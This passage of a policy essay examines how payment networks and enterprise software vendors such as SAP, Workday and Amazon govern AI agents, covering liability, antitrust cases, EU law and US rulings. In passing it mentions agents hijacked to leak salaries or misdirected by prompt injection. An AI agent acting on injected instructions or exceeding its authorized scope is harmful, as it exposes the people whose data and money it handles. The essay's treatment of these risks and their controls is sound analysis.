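The pressure over pornography came from campaigners against sexual exploitation and from a *New York Times* column in December 2020 about videos of child abuse on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped card payments on the site within days of the column. Mastercard then wrote a general rule, in force from October 2021. It requires banks to certify that adult sites verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. The rule also lets people shown in a video ask for its removal.

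Mastercard's rule was a more careful use of the power than the WikiLeaks suspension, because Mastercard published its conditions in advance and aimed them at serious crimes. But performers who lost income as sites and banks became more cautious could not appeal to Mastercard. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site, announced a ban on sexually explicit material and blamed its banks. It dropped the plan six days later, after the banks gave it assurances. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Mastercard's rule.

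In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. Itch.io, a smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including many that had nothing to do with the campaign, while it reviewed them.

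Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage the brand, and that Mastercard had not responded to its request to talk directly. Both accounts can be true, because an acquirer that risks a penalty will read a vague rule broadly. Developers could complain to the store, but the store could only pass the complaint on through the same payment companies.

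A ledger vendor's rules for agents could have the same effect if they let the vendor suspend any agent that might harm its reputation. A customer that risked losing its ledger would remove many harmless agents to be safe. A rule that blocks changes of bank details without a recorded phone call would give customers much less reason to do this.

### New rules for purchasing agents

The networks are now applying this system to AI agents that shop. Card rules distinguish a purchase the customer makes herself from a charge the merchant makes later with her permission, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains why an agent's purchase fits neither category. The customer isn't present when the agent pays, and she may never have dealt with the merchant it chooses. The agent can also fail security checks, because it can't receive the code a bank sends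 to her phone and it often connects from a data centre, which looks suspicious to the bank.

Visa launched Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish approved agents from malicious bots (Visa, 2025). According to FBT Gibbons, an agent gives the merchant three pieces of signed information, which show that the network has approved the agent, link it to a particular customer, and protect the payment details from alteration. Visa's *Security and Trust* adds that Visa vets its AI partners, ties payment tokens to a specific agent, and marks agents' purchases so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. A ledger vendor needs similar controls.

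Visa added provisions on AI agents to its rules on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A company that offers purchasing agents must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Goodwin, 2026).

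Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons made its comparison, and the company controlled agents through its products instead. Its main product for agents, Agent Pay, admits only verified agents and gives them tokens with programmable limits, according to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents. The cardholder can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). A record called Verifiable Intent shows what the cardholder authorized.

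The two networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). PCI DSS similarly began as a merger of separate programmes, but this time the networks are cooperating before most customers have started using the product.

Payments by AI agents are still at an early stage. More than 30 European issuers have completed live purchases by agents, according to Retail Systems' *Visa takes agentic commerce live with European banks and merchants*. In October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But a month earlier its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, had said that people were adopting AI for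 shopping but not yet for payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Sataua cites a survey of British and American fashion shoppers in which only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance.

### When a genuine agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a customer tells her agent to book a flight for under $500, and it books a $480 ticket with a connection too short to make. The agent is registered, its token is valid and the price is within the limit, so every check passes.

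Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, explains that outright fraud mostly follows existing rules, under which the issuer carries the risk if the agent authenticated properly. Suresh, who works for the payment processor Worldpay, finds no clear answer for an agent that misunderstood its instructions, and reports that the networks have not introduced a liability shift for agents. The answers that do exist point in different directions:

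- Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.
- American law lets a credit-card customer dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant then usually bears the loss.
- American Express has promised to back its cardholders' purchases by registered agents, but Suresh notes that this doesn't settle what the merchant pays.
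- Mastercard did not tell Sataua who would be responsible, and referred to its record of the cardholder's instructions.

The record helps if the agent exceeded a written limit, but the customer in the example never mentioned connection times. TinyFish, a technology vendor, adds that neither Visa nor Mastercard had a public dispute code for agents, and that dispute files had no place for the agent's interpretation of its task.

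An agent may also bypass the card networks and all their rules. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. These payments settle instantly and carry no right to a chargeback.

### From purchases to office work

PYMNTS's *Visa Launches Agentic Payments Pilot With BILL and Billtrust* (2026) reports that Visa has started to test agents for business payments with two companies whose software pays invoices and collects payments. If the manufacturer's agent paid suppliers by card, the networks' limits and records could cover its payments too.

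However, the 80,000 euros would probably go by bank transfer, which gives the payer no chargeback. Goodwin explains that under American commercial law, even an unauthorized payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A manufacturer in the United States would therefore usually bear the loss.

The chip-card model is of limited use for invoice fraud. The liability shift worked because card issuers were paying for fraud that shops could prevent, so moving the loss to shops gave them a reason to prevent it. The manufacturer already bears the loss from invoice fraud, so SAP has none to pass on.

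The payment network model would help more where an agent harms someone else, but those harms rarely have a set dollar value. The loss from a $500 counterfeit purchase is exactly $500, and it appears on the bank statement of someone who wants the money back. If an agent leaks 3,000 employees' salaries, the employees bear the harm and may never find out, and no contract sets a dollar value for each leaked salary. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* makes the same point about code review and customer support, where people can object to an agent's work but nobody has to pay for the mistake.

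Errors of this kind are also harder to reverse. A chargeback returns the $500, but a leaked salary cannot be made secret again. A vendor also cannot easily measure whether its rules are working. Visa could count fraud in dollars each month and see it fall at shops with chip terminals, but a vendor cannot count leaks that nobody has discovered.

Visa's charges for late reporting suggest a partial solution to the pricing problem. A firm that misses the three-day deadline can owe up to $100,000 however many card numbers were stolen, so Visa doesn't have to work out what the delay cost. A software vendor could similarly require developers to report a hijacked agent within three days and suspend the access of any developer that didn't, without first putting a value on the leaked salary data.

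## What are the dangers of relying on private gatekeepers?

A vendor that suspends a developer's access may also sell an agent that competes with the developer's. SAP has Joule and Salesforce has Agentforce, and each company decides how other firms' agents may access its customers' records. Even a sensible security rule can win business for the vendor's own product, and a customer can't tell from the rule's wording alone why the vendor wrote it.

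### Four questions about a vendor's rule

Motives are hard to prove. Epic needed years of litigation and Apple's internal messages to show that some of Apple's security reasons were a pretext. A customer or regulator can ask four questions about the rule itself much sooner:

- Do the vendor's own agents meet the same rule?
- Can a rival qualify, within a reasonable time?
- Does the fee track the cost of the check?
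- Would a lighter rule give the same protection?

One bad answer is weak evidence of bad faith, since a vendor can write a clumsy rule with honest intentions. After several bad answers, the vendor should have to produce evidence of the harm its rule prevents.

SAP requires outside agents to use only routes it endorses. This rule is a good test case because SAP has real security reasons for it and also stands to profit from it. SAP's own Joule agents need no endorsement, since SAP built both the agents and their route into the ledger. This exemption is fair if a Joule agent that can change a supplier's bank account has a separate identity, narrow permissions and a full log, and SAP should have to show that it does.

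Rivals can qualify today through SAP's MCP Gateway, through a server the customer runs at its own risk, or by handing the task to a Joule agent. The last option makes them depend on a product they compete with. SAP published the rule two months before it released the gateway, so at first rivals lacked the route that makes the most sense for safety.

The fee is harder to defend, given how SAP bundles the gateway and how long it left its 2027 prices open. Reviewing an agent costs a vendor about the same whether the agent later changes a hundred records or a million. A fee based on cost would therefore be a fixed amount for the review plus a small charge for traffic. A price per action, like the one Salesforce is introducing, depends more on how much the customer gets out of the agent.

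A lighter rule would probably be enough. SAP could require a separate account and a narrowly scoped token for every agent, and require the gateway only for agents that change payments or bank details. It already applies a lighter rule to customers who run their own servers.

These answers suggest that SAP's rule serves a real security purpose but is broader than security requires. The 2027 price will be good further evidence. If it is high, customers will have a strong financial reason to use Joule, regardless of which agent is safer.

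### Celonis v. SAP

A lawsuit over an older kind of software illustrates this conflict of interest. Celonis sells process mining software, which uses a company's records to reconstruct how its work gets done and can show, for example, why invoices wait three weeks for approval. The software has to read large amounts of data from the customer's ledger, which often runs on SAP's software, and SAP owns a competing product, Signavio. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in federal court in San Francisco.

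*Celonis V. SAP Update* (Fulmer, 2026) summarises the allegations from the customer's side. Celonis says SAP issued technical notes that gradually narrowed how customers could extract their own data, leaving only two routes: OData, for which SAP had allegedly withdrawn support, and an SAP product whose fees sometimes exceeded the price of the outside tool. SAP now says it has no plan to restrict OData. Celonis also says SAP's sales teams told customers that using Celonis would break their licences or endanger their move to SAP's newer ledger. According to the complaint, SAP instructed staff in internal materials to make these statements case by case and avoid public communications. SAP denies wrongdoing.

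The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case in June 2025. According to MLex's *SAP gets partial dismissal of US antitrust claims by Celonis* (2025), the judge wanted more detail on SAP's prices and costs. Celonis amended its complaint, and the court let most of it proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

| Claim | What Celonis alleges | Ruling, 27 October 2025 |
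|---|---|---|
| Monopolising access to SAP data | SAP's restrictions shut out rivals | Proceeds |
| Attempting to monopolise process mining | SAP cut off data, and withheld support from customers who didn't use Signavio | Proceeds |
| Anticompetitive pricing | SAP often gave Signavio away with its ledger software | Proceeds |
| Tying | SAP made customers take Signavio or give up Celonis | Dismissed |
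| False advertising | A chart on SAP's website misstated Celonis's prices and features | Proceeds |
| Promissory estoppel (relying on a promise) | SAP broke its promises of openness | Dismissed |
| Interference with business; unfair competition | Much the same conduct | Proceeds |

At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. Judge Vince Chhabria allowed some claims even though he suspected that access to SAP's data might not be a separate market from the ledger software or from process mining. He dismissed the tying claim because Celonis had not shown that SAP coerced anyone. Celonis admitted in its complaint that customers who had moved to the newer ledger still used its main extraction tool without trouble.

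American courts rarely make a company deal with a competitor, but the judge held that this principle did not apply because Celonis was challenging how SAP treated its customers. SAP's rule for outside agents also binds customers, so a developer challenging it might be able to make the same argument. Celonis also complained about SAP's AI product strategy, but the judge said it was unclear whether that allegation would be enough by itself.

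According to Celonis (2025), SAP agreed in June 2025 not to interfere with Celonis's extraction tool, or charge customers extra for using it, until their antitrust case is over. SAP has also filed patent claims against Celonis. MLex's *US judge 'inclined' to sever Celonis claims from SAP patent counterclaims* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judge was inclined to separate these from the antitrust case. Celonis asked in May to file a longer complaint. The trial was then set for 7 December 2026, according to Fulmer.

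Germany's competition authority looked into a similar complaint from Celonis and closed its preliminary investigation on 30 July after finding no evidence of unlawful restrictions, though it will keep monitoring the market (Crofts 2026, *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms*). SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* reports the authority's view that customers have sufficient ways to extract their data for use in other companies' products. SAP adds that its API policy does not restrict them. Because the authority never opened formal proceedings, its decision is weaker support for SAP than the same finding after a full investigation would have been, but it is still evidence against the claim that SAP has locked customers' data in.

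### The July 2026 commitments on software support

In the same month the European Commission ended a separate case against SAP. It did not concern AI agents or access to data. It concerned maintenance and support for SAP software that runs on customers' own servers, and the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns* lists four practices that worried the regulator:

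- SAP stopped customers from ending support for licences they no longer used.
- It charged fees to customers who came back after a break, in some cases as much as they would have paid by staying.
- It systematically extended the initial period in which customers couldn't cancel support.
- It required customers to buy the same support from SAP for all of this software.

SAP will let customers divide their systems and choose a different support provider, or none, for each part. It will also abolish the reinstatement fee and allow customers to end licences in cases such as insolvency or a failed project that was SAP's fault. The commitments apply worldwide for ten years, and an independent trustee will monitor them. SAP could face a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it breaks them. Forrester's *SAP’s EU Settlement Shifts ERP Customer Leverage* notes that the case ended without a finding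 of wrongdoing or a fine.

The concerns show how much a vendor may be able to charge customers who can't easily leave. These customers would also have trouble resisting an unreasonable rule for agents. The commitments make it easier to leave SAP's support, but a customer that does so still runs SAP's ledger under SAP's licence.

### Should users be free to send an agent?

Suppose the manufacturer's finance manager is allowed to open any supplier's file by hand. It isn't obvious why SAP should decide whether she can have an agent do it for her. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that it normally shouldn't. They write mainly about consumers and websites, and propose three principles.

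*Delegation* means that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an agent, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The agent claims no access of its own. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, and to a web browser, which a site shouldn't choose for its visitors.

*Transparency* applies to both agents and platforms. Agents have to identify themselves and show that someone authorized them, and platforms have to disclose what they block and why. If a platform secretly slows an agent down, the user will think she has chosen a bad agent.

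*Proportional restriction* means that a platform may limit agents only to prevent a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Evidence of the risk can come from real incidents or safety tests. A platform can restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud or protect other people's privacy, but not to keep customers locked in, protect its competitive position or guard against speculative harms.

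The argument is weaker for office software. The finance manager's access belongs to her employer, so only her employer can delegate it. A clerk who puts an agent on her laptop without asking has no right to delegate her access to it. Pattison and colleagues also say a service may stop people from sharing an account because the second person might otherwise have paid, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. But many vendors charge per employee. If one agent replaces ten clerks, the vendor may lose ten licences, and it has a fair claim to charge for the agent in some other way.

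*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defends a narrower right, under which a user could authorize an automated proxy to do what she may already do, within set limits, under her own identity and until she revokes permission. This would not permit scraping, bypassing security controls or unlimited API use. The paper uses an economic model to examine who should control such access.

The model has a user, an agent developer and a platform. Each invests before knowing the results. The user designs workflows, the developer adapts its agent and the platform builds security. Because no contract can cover every later change, they bargain over the gains afterwards. Each gets its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

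As an example with invented numbers, suppose the manufacturer, a developer and SAP can together gain €90,000 from an agent that pays invoices.

1. If SAP can refuse the agent, nobody gains anything unless all three take part. Each is equally necessary and gets €30,000.
2. If the manufacturer has a right to use the agent, suppose it and the developer can gain €60,000 without SAP's help. SAP adds €30,000 in the two of the six orders in which it joins last, and nothing in the others. It gets 2 × 30,000 ÷ 6 = €10,000, and the others get €40,000 each.

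If adapting the agent costs €32,000, the developer will build it only in the second case. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm won't make a worthwhile investment if someone else can take too much of the gain afterwards.

A right to delegate creates a different problem. Suppose an agent's errors would cost suppliers and other outsiders €20,000 on average, and €5,000 of security work would reduce that loss to €2,000. The developer doesn't bear the loss, so it skips the work. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, in which a platform must admit an agent that meets a verifiable standard and may refuse one that doesn't.

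| Thousands of euros | Platform decides | User decides | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the gain | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of adaptation and security | 32 | 32 | 37 |
| Developer's profit | –2, so it doesn't build | 8 | 3 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Total gain for everyone | 0 | 38 | 51 |

The ranking depends on the numbers. If adaptation cost €20,000, the developer would build even if SAP could refuse the agent, and SAP could demand the same security work without any certification. Zhang and Xu accept that no arrangement is always best, favouring user control where the agent and the user's own work create most of the value, and platform control where privacy, identity and the safety of shared systems matter more. Their simulations are illustrative and don't estimate the effect on any actual platform.

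Vendors can reply that a user's permission doesn't make an agent safe, since prompt injection can misdirect even a properly authorized agent. This is a good reason to require narrowly scoped access tokens and tests, but it applies equally to the vendors' own agents.

Server load is a weaker objection to agent access. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, but they say most automated load still comes from programs that collect training data. A vendor can limit or charge for heavy traffic from any source.

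The best argument for keeping the vendor's veto is that it protects the vendor's incentive to invest. In the example, SAP's share falls from €30,000 to €10,000 when it loses its veto, with or without certification. If a smaller expected share leads a developer to invest less, it may also lead SAP to spend less on the gateway that everyone depends on. A reasonable fee for certification and traffic could make up for this. Certified delegation is probably the better rule for ordinary ledger look-ups, but the case for a veto is stronger for payments, as long as the vendor gives a reason for refusing that someone else can check.

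### Who wants strict defaults?

A vendor can also be too lenient, because customers choose most of the settings and many vendors earn more when agents do more. The direct loss from a strict rule is small. At 10 cents an action, the list price of a native Salesforce agent action, a rule that stopped 40 payments a week would cost the vendor $4 a week. The bigger risk to the vendor is that a customer tries the agent, finds that it keeps asking for permission, and buys a competitor's.

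Snowflake, a cloud database company, shows what can happen when security is optional. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to copy data from its customers' accounts, and about 165 organisations might have been exposed, according to the security firm Mandiant. Snowflake had left customers to turn on a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and the accounts the thieves entered did not use it. Later that year Snowflake made the second step the default for human users in new accounts. ServiceNow similarly left customers to change the setting that lets its agents enlist one another.

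Vendors can reply that large buyers and insurers will demand controls anyway, and some evidence supports this. Salesforce has required a second login step from all its customers since February 2022, so a vendor can impose a strict rule once buyers regard it as normal. Insurers have pressed for the same control. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an American manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had misstated how widely it used a second login step, and the two sides agreed to cancel it.

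Strict defaults also seem to help. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using its free default security settings had 80% fewer account compromises than its customers overall. The comparison was uncontrolled, and organisations that accept the defaults may differ from the rest in size and in how attractive they are to attackers.

Insurers can protect themselves by excluding AI losses from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that doesn't cover an agent's mistakes has little reason to inspect the settings that allow them. Large buyers will mostly demand protection against their own losses. A manufacturer will insist on payment limits long before it asks for a control that mainly protects job applicants or a supplier's staff.

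### One rule for thousands of companies

A strict default can also do harm if it is wrong, because every customer gets the same mistake. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike quickly caused this kind of harm. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside Windows to catch attackers, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new threats. One of these files relied on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

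CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program weren't protected, because the delay didn't apply to this kind of file.

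A vendor could repair a faulty gateway rule more easily, since the rule runs on the vendor's own machines, but a rule that lets too much through could still do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. For example, German accountants write eighty thousand as 80.000. If an update made the gateway read this as 80, a payment of 80,000 euros would pass a limit of 10,000. Suppose 5,000 companies use the gateway and each company's agents make 500 payments a week, spread evenly over the week. In 78 minutes the gateway would process about 19,000 payments without a working limit. If the vendor had tried the update on 1% of customers first, the number would be about 190.

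An attacker who took over the gateway would do more harm than a faulty update. The theft of tokens from Drift, a single chatbot, affected up to 700 companies. A gateway may hold credentials for every agent its customers run, including agents that can pay suppliers.

Firms also depend on one another's systems in ways they may not notice until something fails. If the manufacturer's managers approve payments in a Microsoft chat window, for example, an outage at Microsoft 365 would stop payments in SAP's ledger even though SAP's software was working. The manufacturer would then have to wait or switch off the approval rule, which would be tempting on payday. It should have a slower backup method for approving payments, such as a form inside the ledger.

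Splitting the job among thousands of separate gateways would limit the spread of a mistake, but many companies would maintain theirs badly or install security updates late. It is probably safer to keep shared gateways and require vendors to release new rules in stages, with an easy way for each customer to return to the previous version.

### Cut-offs, staff records and governments

Vendors can cut off an agent, or a whole company, much faster than anyone can appeal. The customer at least has a contract with the vendor. A small developer whose agent connects through the customer's account may not have one, and a supplier waiting for payment almost certainly doesn't. Game developers had the same problem when stores removed their work to satisfy payment companies.

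Vendors need to act first in an emergency. If SAP suspects that thieves have hijacked a developer's agent, it should be able to suspend the agent within minutes. It could then give the developer and its customers the reason the same day, and have someone outside the team that sells Joule review the decision within two working days. The European Commission's case shows that such a process is possible. SAP has agreed to set up an internal body to hear complaints about how it applies the support commitments, in addition to the outside trustee, although neither covers decisions about agents.

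The records that make agents accountable can also expose what employees do. In November 2020 Microsoft faced criticism for Productivity Score, a tool that let managers see by name how often each employee used email, chat and shared documents. Microsoft removed the names within days. Agent logs can reveal much more. A vendor could forbid customers to rank staff with these logs, but it has little commercial reason to do so because the customer, not the staff, pays for the software.

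Governments can use a vendor's control as well. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and chat. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after ending them. The sanctions were public and had a legal basis in the EU, but they led an American company to disable an Indian company's office software before any Indian court had considered the matter.

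An agent registry that recorded which model each agent uses would give governments a more precise tool. Officials could press a vendor to block every agent built on a particular company's model, and the vendor could do so in an afternoon. That would be valuable if the model had a dangerous flaw, but it would work just as well against a developer that had merely displeased the government. WikiLeaks faced similar treatment when payment companies cut it off without a conviction.

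## What does the law require of these platforms, and how could it direct their power?

No general law in the EU or the United States yet seems to require a software vendor to police an agent just because the agent uses its platform. Existing laws put duties on companies that make or use AI, cloud providers whose customers want to leave, and suppliers that banks depend on. Lawmakers could require vendors to control agents, to admit them on fair terms, or both.

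### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
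|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logs, and keep those under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, question and override its output | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
| Stopping | Build in a stop button or similar way to halt the system safely | Suspend use and report it if the system appears to pose a risk |
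| Telling people | Register the system in an EU database | Tell workers before using it on them, and tell applicants that it helps decide about them |

Six months of logs would be too little to find the slight hiring bias that Chan and colleagues describe. An agent's bias builds up over several years, and an investigator would need logs from the whole period. The law also requires a provider to be able to halt its own system, but it doesn't require the vendor that holds the staff files to have a kill switch that cuts off that system's access.

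None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, and the duties were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers therefore have a reason to release hiring agents before December 2027. The exemption is also hard to apply to agents, because many developers replace the underlying model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant design change, most agents will soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, an agent could behave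 quite differently in 2029 and still be exempt.

### The payment agent and the hiring agent

The manufacturer's accounts payable agent probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers. If so, the Act's rules on logs and stop buttons wouldn't apply to the agent's developer or the manufacturer, let alone SAP. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but guidelines can only interpret the list.

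An agent that ranks job applicants is on the list. Suppose a start-up sells such an agent, and the manufacturer connects it to Workday, where it reads applications and writes a score into each file. The start-up is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. Workday is neither, because it only admits the agent. Workday would become the provider if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. It is also the provider of any ranking agent it builds itself.

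Article 25(4) might still give Workday a smaller duty. A company that supplies tools, services or components used in a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the provider that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Workday's API could count as such a service, because the agent can't rank anyone without the applications. The July amendments added fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. They also require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether an API counts. Even on the broadest reading, Workday would have to help the start-up follow the law but wouldn't have to check whether the rankings were fair.

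American law may reach further when the vendor supplies the ranking tool. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in July 2024 allowed a claim that a company screening applicants with AI had acted as the employer's agent. That theory is harder to apply to a vendor that only lets another company's tool connect to its platform.

Data protection law comes closest to requiring platforms to control which agents they admit. A vendor that hosts staff files in the cloud processes personal data for its customer, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the vendor to keep security appropriate to the risk. If Workday let any connected agent read every salary, it might break that rule. But the rule doesn't protect the 80,000 euros, because a forged invoice email isn't mainly a personal data problem.

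### EU laws on switching, cloud services and banks' suppliers

The EU Data Act has applied since September 2025 and helps customers leave a cloud provider. The provider can demand at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, the provider can't charge for switching. A manufacturer that dislikes its vendor's rules for AI agents can therefore take its data elsewhere, but it would still have to retrain staff and rebuild reports. The Data Act's better-known right of access covers data from connected machines such as tractors, so it doesn't give access to the ledger.

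The Data Act also requires providers of cloud software to offer free, open interfaces so that customers can switch services, and much of this requirement also applies when customers use two services side by side. An outside agent that runs on another company's cloud and works on SAP's ledger looks similar to side-by-side use, so a developer could argue that SAP has to give the agent an interface. But the drafters were thinking of data moving between cloud services, and it is unclear whether a court would accept the argument for an agent that changes records.

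The Digital Markets Act, which made Apple allow other app marketplaces, could impose stronger duties. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should come under the Act, which it aims to finish in about 12 months. In a third, with a target of 18 months, it is examining whether the Act's rules suit cloud services. These investigations concern cloud infrastructure more than accounting and HR software. The Act's usual threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU also fits consumer platforms much better than accounting software, so SAP or Workday would probably come under the Act only if the Commission used its power to designate firms below the threshold.

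DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, gives regulators direct oversight of some platform vendors. It has applied since January 2025. Banks and insurers must secure audit rights and an exit plan in contracts for important software, and European regulators supervise the suppliers they consider critical. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including SAP, Microsoft and Oracle but not Salesforce, Workday or ServiceNow. The lead regulator can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for obstructing an inspection, but can only recommend changes to its security. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can make banks stop using it.

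Those regulators could ask SAP how quickly it can cut off a hijacked agent. The manufacturer has no such rights because it isn't a financial firm, though it would benefit if SAP improved the control for everyone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on whether a platform may refuse a user's agent is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can buy things on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to stop. It particularly objected that Comet didn't send a line of text identifying itself as an agent, which would have let Amazon block it.

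Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A trial court barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which means a person. He reasoned that the user was the one who entered Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

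Amazon offered little evidence of harm. It suggested that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, a harm the court considered too abstract. Of the security risks Amazon's expert described, only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association filed a brief supporting the request, arguing that the decision left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused the rehearing in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues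 in the trial court.

The ruling does not give users a right to send an agent. Smith limited it to the two hacking laws and the facts of the case, and said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an agent whose servers contact a website directly could still lead to liability. Pattison and colleagues, writing before the decision, thought courts were moving toward requiring permission from both the user and the platform. The Ninth Circuit didn't reach that question, because it found that Perplexity had not gained access.

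For office software, the ruling matters most when a vendor wants to act against an agent's developer. SAP can enforce its API policy through its contract with the manufacturer. It may have no contract with the developer, and the hacking law probably won't help either if the agent clicks through SAP's screens on a clerk's laptop. A developer whose agent calls SAP's API from the developer's own servers faces greater legal risk. The effect on safety is perverse, because developers now have a legal reason to prefer the route where vendors have the most trouble recognising agents. Terms of service that require every agent to identify itself would reduce the problem if customers enforced them.

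A vendor could also sue for trespass, an old claim about interference with property. Pattison and colleagues describe a case from 2000 in which eBay won a court order against a company whose program made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel because the defendant's emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. SAP would need better evidence than it has published so far that customers' own agents damage or slow its systems.

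### American standards and bills

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents and control their permissions, using existing standards for managing logins by people and programs. NIST's standards are voluntary but become binding when a law refers to them or a buyer writes them into a contract. A regulator could therefore refer to them instead of inventing its own definition of an agent's identity.

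Congress has concentrated on the developers of the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act's July version covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

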